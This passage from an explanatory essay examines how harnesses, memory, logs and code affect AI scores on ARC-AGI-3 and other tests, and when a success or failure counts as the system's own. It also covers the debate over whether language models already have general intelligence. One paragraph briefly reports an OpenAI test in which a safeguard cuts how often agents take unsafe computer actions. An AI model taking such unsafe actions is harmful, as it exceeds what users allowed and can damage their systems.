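At this setting the model should produce little or no private reasoning, so the adapter would have hardly any to keep. If so, most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from something else, most likely compaction, which summarises old moves, whereas the Standard harness drops them. For Astra, retaining what has happened in a game may matter more than reasoning at length before each move.

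Astra may still be reasoning with effort set to "none", because a model can also reason in its visible reply, and the Standard harness carries the whole reply over to the next turn. This might explain why Astra did better in that harness at "none" (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%). At low effort, some of the reasoning may move into the private part, which the harness then deletes. The "none" runs also cost more than the "max" runs in both harnesses, so Astra must have made more moves or written more per move. Comparing the length of its visible replies at each setting would help test this explanation.

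### Notes, memory and code

The tests of Astra involve three kinds of help. In the Standard harness, Astra has very little memory beyond the notes it writes, but it chooses well what to write down. ARC Prize found that these notes recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand of Astra's own. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces.

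The Provider Adapter is closer to ordinary memory. A person who works out on move 3 that a key rotates a block doesn't have to work it out again on move 4. The comparison is imperfect because people can't recall every word of an earlier thought.

The Duke team's PRO-LONG harness lets the model write and run programs as a tool. It also supplies a complete record of the game, which works as an external memory. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

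| Condition | What the model has | Closest human equivalent | Did the human testers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Notes it chooses to keep | A notebook | No |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning and a summary of older turns | Ordinary memory | Yes |
| PRO-LONG | A full record of the game and a place to run code | A perfect logbook and a computer | No |

The human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could use their own memories, so the Provider Adapter is the fairest of the three setups for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize says that people and AI received identical information. That may be true of each turn, but only the people could count on remembering information from earlier turns.

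The models were probably also at a disadvantage because they got the board as text, while people saw a coloured picture. ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't test vision, and Astra's near-perfect score is not evidence that it can judge how far someone is standing from a light pole.

Part of the human lead may still have come from spatial skill rather than from learning rules faster. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five of the public games as short strings of text, and on these versions people lost their advantage in number of steps. The conversion was only approximate, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature.

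None of the three conditions fixes the memory gap for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero. The notes and the retained reasoning last for only one game, while the Hendrycks test measures what a system remembers days later.

### What a record and code add

Fox and colleagues measured the effect of these aids separately. They started with an ordinary coding agent, a language model that can run programs and keep its own files. They then added a log in which the harness records every move and the resulting board. On the public games, the log raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. The gains for the three models they tested ranged from 15.7 to 21.0 points.

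They also gave GPT-5.5 the log but took away some of its tools:

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and all tools | 41.2% |

A log that the model could only read helped no more than code without a log. Most of the gain came from combining the log with code, probably because a log can exceed 300,000 lines, too many to read at every turn.

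The log also helped mainly in certain games. In one, the player steers two blocks through a maze at the same time. The agent with the log wrote a simulation of the game, searched it for routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%. The scoring rules don't count simulated moves, so the agent could search without a penalty, whereas the human testers had to plan in their heads.

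In two other games the log made little difference, because the current board already showed nearly everything the player needed to know. Once the model had the log, letting it keep its own files between turns barely helped: it scored 41.2% with the files and 40.7% without them.

PRO-LONG's instructions contain little advice on how to play and run to about 30 lines, versus around 600 for a rival harness that has the model build a simulation of each game. With GPT-5.5, the rival harness scored 45.1%, only about four points more than PRO-LONG, and used 5.8 times as many tokens. With PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 seems to have worked out most of its strategy without human guidance.

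### Other tests

Fox and colleagues also tried their log on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single run can last more than 10,000 moves. The score is an estimate of how often human players who get that far go on to win. Each model played five runs in a row. GPT-5.6's best run averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3's best run averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it.

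The log made a modest difference in the first run, when there were no earlier deaths to learn from. By the fifth run, scores were about twice as high with the log as without it. This comparison comes closer than ARC-AGI-3 to testing lasting memory, although Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't count it because they switch external tools off.

An aid can also make little difference because a model hardly needs it. OpenAI ran an internal test of safe computer use with and without Auto-review, a safeguard that can block an agent's actions. On this test, where lower scores are better, Auto-review cut Sol's score from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%.

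Companies often publish a model's score only with tools or only without them. OpenAI's launch table, for example, lists Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam only with tools (57.2%) and its score on ScreenSpot-Pro only without them (92.7%), so neither figure shows how much tools change its performance. A reader who compares one model's score with tools to another's without them could easily attribute to the first model's intelligence a gain that came from a search engine.

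### What these comparisons can establish

When the weights and tasks stay the same, a large and repeatable change in the score must come from the harness. This comparison is more informative than most comparisons between models, which differ in many ways at once, but it works only if everything else stays the same. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the official harness and 24.0% as a coding agent, but the first score is for the semi-private games and the second is for the easier public ones, so the difference doesn't measure the value of the tools.

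When Fox and colleagues count GPT-5.5's best result from five runs of each game, its score with the log rises from 41.2% to 60.1%. This 18.9-point gain is slightly larger than the gain from adding the log.

When a system succeeds with memory and tools, that can show why it failed without them. Sol's improvement shows that it could learn more about these games than its first score suggested. Failures are harder to interpret. The Duke harness didn't help Opus 4.6 on one game, but a different harness might have. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took a later model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level.

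The comparison also can't show how much of a success is due to the model. ARC Prize's replay program gets a perfect score with no intelligence, while PRO-LONG leaves nearly all the thinking to the model, and many harnesses fall in between. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists what a harness may control, including memory, tools, planning and the number of calls to the model. Scores also can't settle whether a system deserves credit for an assisted success.

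A model tested without added tools may still be using some. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company could be running tools behind its own interface, where testers can't see them. It also predicts that the best ideas from outside harnesses will become part of the models. This happened with step-by-step reasoning. Researchers found that prompting a model to reason this way improved its answers, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it without being prompted. Something similar may be happening with memory. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, Astra can now keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, which is close to what Fox and colleagues added from outside.

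Finally, a gain on these games may not carry over to other tasks. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a program can simulate them exactly, but not a kitchen or a conversation. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and says that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. With the Provider Adapter, scores are so high that the benchmark can measure almost no further improvement. In September ARC Prize was considering how its next benchmark might test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves, but it hadn't announced a successor.

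## When a failure or an assisted success counts as the system's own

A judgement about general capability has to allow for scores that are too low and scores that are too high. GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on the ARC-AGI-3 games understated what it could do, and the perfect score of ARC Prize's replay program reflects no ability.

### Capability and performance

Performance is what a system does on a particular occasion, while capability is what it could do under suitable conditions. Linguists and psychologists similarly distinguish performance from "competence", a term that comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the distinction with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails because of nerves.

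In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. On a modest reading, a model can try without having wishes, as long as its prompt or training directs its output towards the task. The condition that the model tries matters because developers train chatbots to refuse some requests. A chatbot that won't explain how to pick a lock may be able to, so its refusal isn't evidence that it can't.

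Researchers set very different thresholds for "reliably." *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the model's chance of success on one attempt exceeds a threshold of about 0.1% to 1%. If that chance is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a stricter standard to exclude lucky guesses. It also points out that after 128 failures in a row, a model's true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

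The lower standard makes sense when a program can check every attempt, as with a formal proof. It is useless to someone who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash, gets 98 wrong answers and two right ones, and cannot tell which are right.

An average score can also hide whether a model has lost an ability or become unreliable. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that attempts ten tasks four times each and normally solves nine of them every time. Under harder conditions, it might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, or it might solve each of the nine on some attempts but none of them on all four. The average could be 60% in both cases. But a model that can no longer solve some tasks probably needs more training, while an unreliable one may only need a way to check its answers.

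*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of test items that require similar operations under similar conditions. By this definition, neither one right answer about a car wash nor a total score on a benchmark that mixes different kinds of items establishes a capability.

### Fair comparisons between species and machines

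Psychologists have long had to compare minds that can't all take the same test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that they will fall. This may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that unsupported objects fall. Researchers therefore tested them with puppet shows, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air, as if surprised.

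Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence of a real limit than a failure to speak would have been.

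Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair to both. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier label a picture of a cat as a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers, the changes needed to fool them became large enough that the cat looked doglike to people too.

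Testers can also impose a machine's limits on people. One classifier, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, called a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from similar labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Finally, testers can use different materials for different subjects, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money.

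One gap that remained under this kind of scrutiny was in judging whether two shapes were the same or different. People find this trivial, but nine image classifiers did little better than chance. People and classifiers had the same two answers to choose from, and the researchers ruled out differences in sharpness of vision. Firestone concludes that the difference was probably deep. Those classifiers were simpler than today's language models, so the result is weak evidence about Astra, but the same approach would work for light poles and clocks.

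### Two errors about machines

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence one-sidedly, readily doubting a language model's successes but accepting its failures at face value. They call the second habit "auxiliary oversight" because researchers overlook auxiliary factors, which are obstacles that aren't part of the ability in question.

The wording of a test can be such an obstacle. Hu and Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also measured which sentence the models assigned a higher probability, and the models often did better on this measure. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a young child who speaks correctly might also fail it.

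Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In one study, people handled sentences with nested clauses better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Models can also fail because they have too little computation. One experimental model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars. With a few internal steps, it favoured "jars". With more steps, it switched to "glow sticks" without further training.

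The other error is "mechanistic chauvinism", dismissing a successful strategy because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf would say that a model can add if it uses a general method that works on new cases, even one that no human would think of. A model that only looked up sums in a memorised table couldn't add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates this bias to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", the refusal to see humanlike abilities in other animals.

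These arguments are useful, but they could excuse almost any failure. Language models did well at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", then did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a code interpreter. But someone could equally say that keeping track of positions is part of reasoning in an unfamiliar alphabet. Such an excuse is convincing only if a tester removes the supposed obstacle and the failure disappears.

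*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) applies that idea to models that process images. It gives a model the correct answers to the steps a task depends on, much as a written description of a street supplies the positions a model may have misread. It also gives the model wrong answers to test how easily earlier mistakes mislead it.

Human failures need equally careful interpretation. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar, where researchers may excuse human slips as performance errors but expect near-perfect scores before crediting a model with the same ability.

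### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four puzzles and gradually made the puzzles larger. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), led to an argument about when a failure shows inability.

| Puzzle | What the solver has to do | Where models began to fail badly |
|---|---|---|
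| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, with no disk on a smaller one | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue pieces in a row by sliding and jumping forwards | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, with no actor near a rival agent unless their own is present | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
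| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 4 or 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1, depending on its settings |

On easy versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond some size both scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

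Lawsen (2025) replied to Shojaee and colleagues within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible because they had six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models were marked as failing when they didn't solve them. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these puzzles but noted that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, so the mistake didn't explain the collapse in performance.

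Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move needs about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models chose to stop early, as one did when it wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

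That may explain some unfinished answers, but not wrong moves. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list.

A better defence is that small errors add up, though this can't be the whole explanation either. If a model got 1% of its moves wrong at every puzzle size, it would finish five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Accuracy could therefore collapse even if the model still knew the method. But a first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of 2% or 3% per move, and at that rate a model would fail about half of all five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so its errors must have become more frequent as the puzzles grew. Accumulated errors can't easily explain failures in River Crossing after four or five moves.

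### What the reruns showed

Lawsen asked four models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The models did so with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. This is good evidence that the models could express the method, but weaker evidence that they could work it out themselves. As Shojaee and colleagues point out, the models' training data probably included standard programs for such a famous puzzle.

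Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-length explanation more directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one ended. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, even though no single answer had to be long. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse, struggling from four disks and often going back and forth without finishing. The stepwise test rules out answer length as the main cause, but not accumulated errors, since one bad move still ruined the whole attempt.

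When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This takes 197 crossings but very little thought, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Gemini did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works and the solver has to search for a safe order.

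The models of 2025 still couldn't carry out a known procedure accurately over a few hundred written steps, and they had trouble with some short puzzles that required real search. Neither weakness shows that their reasoning was an illusion. Shojaee and colleagues give no human results for comparison, and a person who had to list 255 moves without touching any disks would probably make mistakes too.

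More recent models still do better when they can check their work, but the strongest seem to need it less. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compared direct answers to logic puzzles with attempts in which the model could test its moves and correct them. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 28.6% of 84 puzzles directly and 33.3% of the same puzzles when it could check its moves. Models without strong reasoning gained as much as 30 points.

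### Success without the ability

When a person solves a difficult problem, people reasonably assume she can solve similar ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warns against making the same assumption about machines, according to *Performance and Competence*, a blog post about an interview with him. A machine's success may have a much narrower cause.

A system that does well on a test may have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, whereas people did better in 2025. This may be because the 2024 questions and answers were in the models' training data. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or replacing them with similar ones, because a system with real skill should still do well after such small changes.

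A system may also rely on a shortcut. Many older image classifiers recognised animals mostly by texture, which works on ordinary photographs, but they labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Firestone notes that the same kind of classifier learned to use shape once its training pictures made texture useless. The shortcut therefore came from the training and was not a permanent limit.

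Finally, developers can put part of the solution into the harness, as they did to different degrees for the Pokémon games. Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games in which the player explores towns and caves and must win eight badges before the final battles. In February 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in Red, while an older Claude model had never left the house where the game begins. In May Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue, using a harness that an independent engineer known as Joel Z wrote.

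| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Screenshots and some data from the game's memory | Screenshots and a fuller text description |
| Map | The current screen only | A text map of everywhere the model had explored |
| Finding a route | A tool that walks to a chosen spot on the screen | A second copy of Gemini with instructions for planning longer routes |
| Boulder puzzles | No special help | Another copy of Gemini with an explanation of how boulders move |

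Gemini's success doesn't show that it was the better player, and Joel Z warned viewers not to treat the runs as a benchmark. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 explains that the model needed the text supplied by the harness because it had trouble reading the Game Boy screen.

Copies of Gemini planned the routes and solved the boulder puzzles, so Joel Z hadn't programmed the answers. But he had identified these as the hard parts and set up a specialist for each, work a player would normally have to do alone. In later runs he let Gemini write its own tools, so a success in those runs is better evidence about the model.

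### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues think that aids can make a whole field overestimate its progress. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength or an outside aid to make up for a missing ability. Their main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Developers use a model that rereads all of a company's code every time, instead of one that learns the software over several weeks. This is expensive, and too much text can overload the model's attention. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think the method will work for projects where experience builds up over weeks.

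Hendrycks and colleagues' other example is search. A model that misremembers a fact, such as the population of Peru, can look it up, but they argue that this hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no growing record of its own experience. A search engine can't supply that record, which might include what a colleague meant by a remark last Tuesday.

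The argument depends on how the system performs outside the cases the aid handles well. If rereading works for an afternoon but not for a month, an evaluator who runs only afternoon-long tests will overestimate the system. That is a good reason to run longer tests, but not to discount every aid in advance.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept something close to this. They suggest that real long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, so they don't object to separate parts as such. They worry about long contexts mostly because these work badly. But their memory tests switch off every external tool, which would disqualify a notes system even if it worked perfectly.

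### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that an external record can be part of a person's memory. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

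Their idea, now known as the parity principle, is that an outside process is part of someone's thinking if people would call it thinking had it happened inside the head. Otto's notebook qualifies, unlike an ordinary library book, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without question, and agreed with the information when he wrote it down.

People also rely on everyday tools, and we don't consider an accountant incompetent for using a spreadsheet. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, both people and models will usually have calculators and search engines.

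The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to a thinking process doesn't make something part of it. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, the memory belongs to Otto together with his notebook, since he can't find the museum without it. By the same reasoning, a language model with a notes file may have lasting memory while the model alone has none. Much of the apparent conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues would be resolved if both sides said which of the two they are judging.

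Notes may not do everything that memory does. Otto can keep an address in his notebook, but not the ability to juggle. Hendrycks and colleagues also test whether a system applies someone's preferences days later without a reminder. A system that relies on a notes file passes that test only if it consults the file at the right moment without being told to.

### Six kinds of help

Letting a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next is the easiest kind of help to accept. It works for any task, the model produced the reasoning itself, and people do much the same with their own memories. Even someone who worries about contortions can accept it, because tests of human reasoning don't wipe the subject's memory after every move.

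A general notebook also passes the parity test if it is always available. The model has to decide what to write down and how to use it later, so good notes are partly its own achievement. But a fair comparison with people would give them notebooks too.

Success with a calculator is harder to judge because the answer depends on what someone is claiming. A system that gets household accounts right with a calculator can do household accounts, but it hasn't shown that it can do arithmetic without one. The model also contributes by choosing the right tool at the right time. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with a code tool tried to do a calculation in its own reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, although it had used the tool correctly when it answered without reasoning first.

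Code that the model writes itself deserves more credit than a ready-made solver, especially when the problem is new. In Fox and colleagues' work, the agent that simulated an ARC-AGI-3 maze had to discover how the maze worked before it could write the program, whereas a program for the Tower of Hanoi may require only recall. Shojaee and colleagues similarly see value in tools when the algorithm is unknown and the model has to develop it. However, the maze agent hasn't shown that it could find the route without running a program.

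A solver that a developer writes for one task is a problem for the parity principle, because people would call it thinking if it were in a person's head. People also have specialised abilities that they didn't choose or build, such as recognising faces, so the solver's outside origin isn't a sufficient objection. The main objection is that the solver is useless for anything else, so success with it gives no reason to expect success on other tasks.

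Whether a success achieved with a human helper counts as the system's own depends on what the helper does. The assistant who recited the alphabet to Jean-Dominique Bauby didn't write his memoir, because Bauby chose every letter. A programmer who spots each mistake in a model's code and tells it to try again supplies much of the judgement, even if the model writes every line.

### Criteria for giving credit

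These cases suggest four questions about any aid: whether it works for many tasks, who built it or chose how to use it, whether it is always available in normal use, and whether the human subjects had something similar.

| Aid | Works for many tasks? | Who built it or directs it? | Available in normal use? | Did people have the like? | Who gets the credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning | Yes | The model writes it | If the product keeps it | Yes, their memories | The model |
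| General notebook | Yes | The model writes it | If the product includes it | Sometimes | The system, with a large share for the model |
| Calculator | Yes, if they involve sums | The model decides when to use it | Usually | At work, but not in every test | The system, but not for arithmetic |
| Code the model writes | Yes | The model | If it can run programs | Rarely | The system, with a larger share for the model on new problems |
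| Solver for one task | No | A developer | Only for that task | No | Mostly the developer |
| Human helper | Yes | Depends on who makes the decisions | Rarely | Depends on the test | Shared, unless the helper only follows instructions |

How much each question matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants its invoices processed needs to know that the aid will be available every day, but has little reason to care who built it. A researcher comparing a model with people needs to know what help the people had. For a claim of general capability, the most important question is whether the aid works for many tasks, because a system with a separate solver for each task would fail on a new task.

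The same questions apply to failures. If a test removes a general aid that the product normally includes and that people have in their heads, a failure is weak evidence of inability. If a system fails with everything it normally has, the failure is its own, even if the control software is at fault and not the language model.

Gemini's run through Pokémon Blue counts partly as its own success. People had made a text map for that game and picked out the hardest parts in advance. But the model had to choose its battles and pursue a distant goal over hundreds of hours. The run is therefore decent evidence that Gemini could carry out a long plan with a prepared map, and almost no evidence that it could find its way by looking at the screen.

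## The argument that current systems already qualify, and the replies

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), published in Nature seven months before Astra's launch, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that the language models of the time were already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The four come from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, and their article is a short invited comment, not a research paper. If they are right, a system can misjudge who could touch a light pole and still have general intelligence.

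### The argument in Nature

The article starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes the main steps, and its readers quote more in the comments. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence.
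2. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability.
3. People infer each other's intelligence from what others say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they should judge machines the same way.
4. The behaviour of language models is at least as good as the behaviour that people accept as evidence of general intelligence in each other.
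5. So language models have general intelligence.

An article by Erika Johnson for the University of California describes three tiers of support for the fourth premise. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues argue that leading models already meet the first two tiers.

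They don't claim to know exactly where general intelligence begins. People clearly have it, a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, and they think this is enough to judge other cases. That is a reasonable way to use a vague word, but it works best when a new case closely resembles one of the clear ones. Astra resembles a person in some ways and a calculator in others, since it is far better than most people at some tasks and fails at others that almost anyone can do.

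The first premise, that people have general intelligence, is an assumption. Chen and colleagues openly set aside the opposing view, which is close to LeCun's. Most critics accept the premise because rejecting it wouldn't help them argue that people are generally intelligent and machines aren't.

The second premise is harder to assess. Chen tells Johnson that no individual human knows everything or solves every problem. This is a good answer to someone who would disqualify a model for being bad at Finnish tax law, but a poor one to someone who points to the light pole, because nearly everyone can do the same large set of ordinary tasks, even though no one can do most specialised ones.

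One of the article's examples has the same limitation. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, so general intelligence doesn't require every ability found in nature. But an example about an ability humans lack doesn't address the concern of language models' critics, who are worried about abilities that humans share.

The tiers also leave out simple grounded tasks. They rank achievements by how impressive they would be in a person, so they omit abilities that people take for granted, such as seeing that a falling letter will miss a stop sign. "Practical reasoning" in the expert tier comes closest, but models that could solve olympiad problems still advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash. Reaching the expert tier would be good evidence that a person has all the ordinary abilities below it, but language models need separate tests for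 those abilities.

### Bodies, world models and odd errors

Chen and colleagues answer a series of objections, some much more convincingly than others. One objection is that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

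Two readers of Daily Nous object to this reply. Daniel Story points out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then calls it human-centred bias to expect the motor skills that some human tasks need. Will Conner adds that the radio alien may be intelligent without being generally intelligent, and that Hawking had a body. Story's objection can be answered because the definition covers only cognitive tasks, and moving an arm arguably isn't one. Conner is right about the alien, because a brilliant radio conversation reveals little about anything that didn't come up in it.

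But the reply about bodies also doesn't apply to the failures that matter most here. Judging from a photograph whether someone could reach a pole requires no movement, so Hawking could presumably have answered that question with his speech synthesizer.

Other critics say that language models have no model of the world. The article replies that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan, another reader, complains that this ignores Searle, who denied that correct answers show understanding. But the article's definition is sensible for a question about capability, and testers can use it. Astra got such a prediction wrong when asked whether the "T" in the Wal-Mart sign would land on the stop sign if it fell. By the article's definition, models have a good world model for some things and a poor one for others.

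The article answers the complaint that models make things up by noting that people also have false memories and biases, which they often assert with confidence. This is true, and demanding perfect accuracy from a machine would be unfair. However, a reader, nikolasdi, observes that a philosophy professor can usually say which topics she is shaky on, and that her mistakes would probably be in those topics. If a model's mistakes are much less predictable than a professor's, the same error rate does more damage, because users don't know which answers to check.

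The article also dismisses the objection that models need vastly more examples than children do, on the grounds that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is right about chess, but the slow learner will have mastered far fewer games by the age of forty and may be a bad choice for a job that keeps changing. On Chollet's definition, the difference in learning speed would be a difference in intelligence.

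Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence doesn't require independent goals, because an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. Conner thinks a generally intelligent system may need to form new goals when its situation changes. This disagreement matters little for an assistant that answers questions, but it matters a lot under OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be highly autonomous. The Oracle would fail that definition however accurate its answers were.

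### Whether machines deserve the same inference as people

The third premise is that people should treat machines as they treat each other. Alfredo Vannacci rejects this in a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026). He argues that the article compares the outputs of people and models as if both were black boxes, when only people are. Nobody fully knows how human minds produce behaviour, but engineers built language models, and their operating principle, the statistical prediction of tokens, is known. In his view, this principle is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. Establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

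No machine could provide such evidence, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. The same is presumably true of brains. If neuroscientists explained human thought completely, Vannacci's standard would imply that people had never been intelligent, or that they stopped being intelligent once their thought was explained. "Token prediction" also explains much less than he suggests. The term describes how developers trained a model and how the model produces output, but not why one proof is correct and another isn't. Bergen tells Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

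The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a stronger case in the comments at Daily Nous, arguing that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. An enormous table listing a good reply to every possible input would in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. So it is legitimate to consider where the behaviour came from. He compares this to judging fruit in a grocery store. A glance is normally enough, but not for a shopper who knows that many people have been making convincing fake fruit.

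The table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. This is less of a problem for claims about capability, since a table that contained a good answer to everything would be extremely capable, whatever else it lacked. Maudlin's fruit is the more useful example because it shows that the same evidence can support different conclusions about different things.

Karpathy pointed out that one skill is a fair guide to another in people but not in AI systems. A model's success in research mathematics is therefore poor evidence of everyday competence. This matters for judging generality even to someone who doesn't care whether machines understand anything.

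Chen and colleagues say in Nature that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have already provided. That is true, but it isn't a double standard, because listeners already know a great deal about people and so need only a short conversation to judge a person. A fair test of a model has to directly check the abilities that listeners take for granted in a person. Chen and colleagues therefore make a good case that language models are intelligent in some sense, but a considerably weaker case that their intelligence is general.

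### The argument from simple failures

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. A generally capable system can do the things that nearly every adult can do.
2. Current systems fail at some of those things.
3. So current systems aren't generally capable.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in Information Age that he is very confident someone will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

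The first premise is too strict if it means that a single failure disqualifies a system, since no adult would pass either. If a test has 100 different tasks, each of which 95% of adults can do, the average adult will fail five. A fairer premise is that a generally capable system fails about as few of these tasks as an ordinary adult does, so a system that failed six would qualify but one that failed forty wouldn't.

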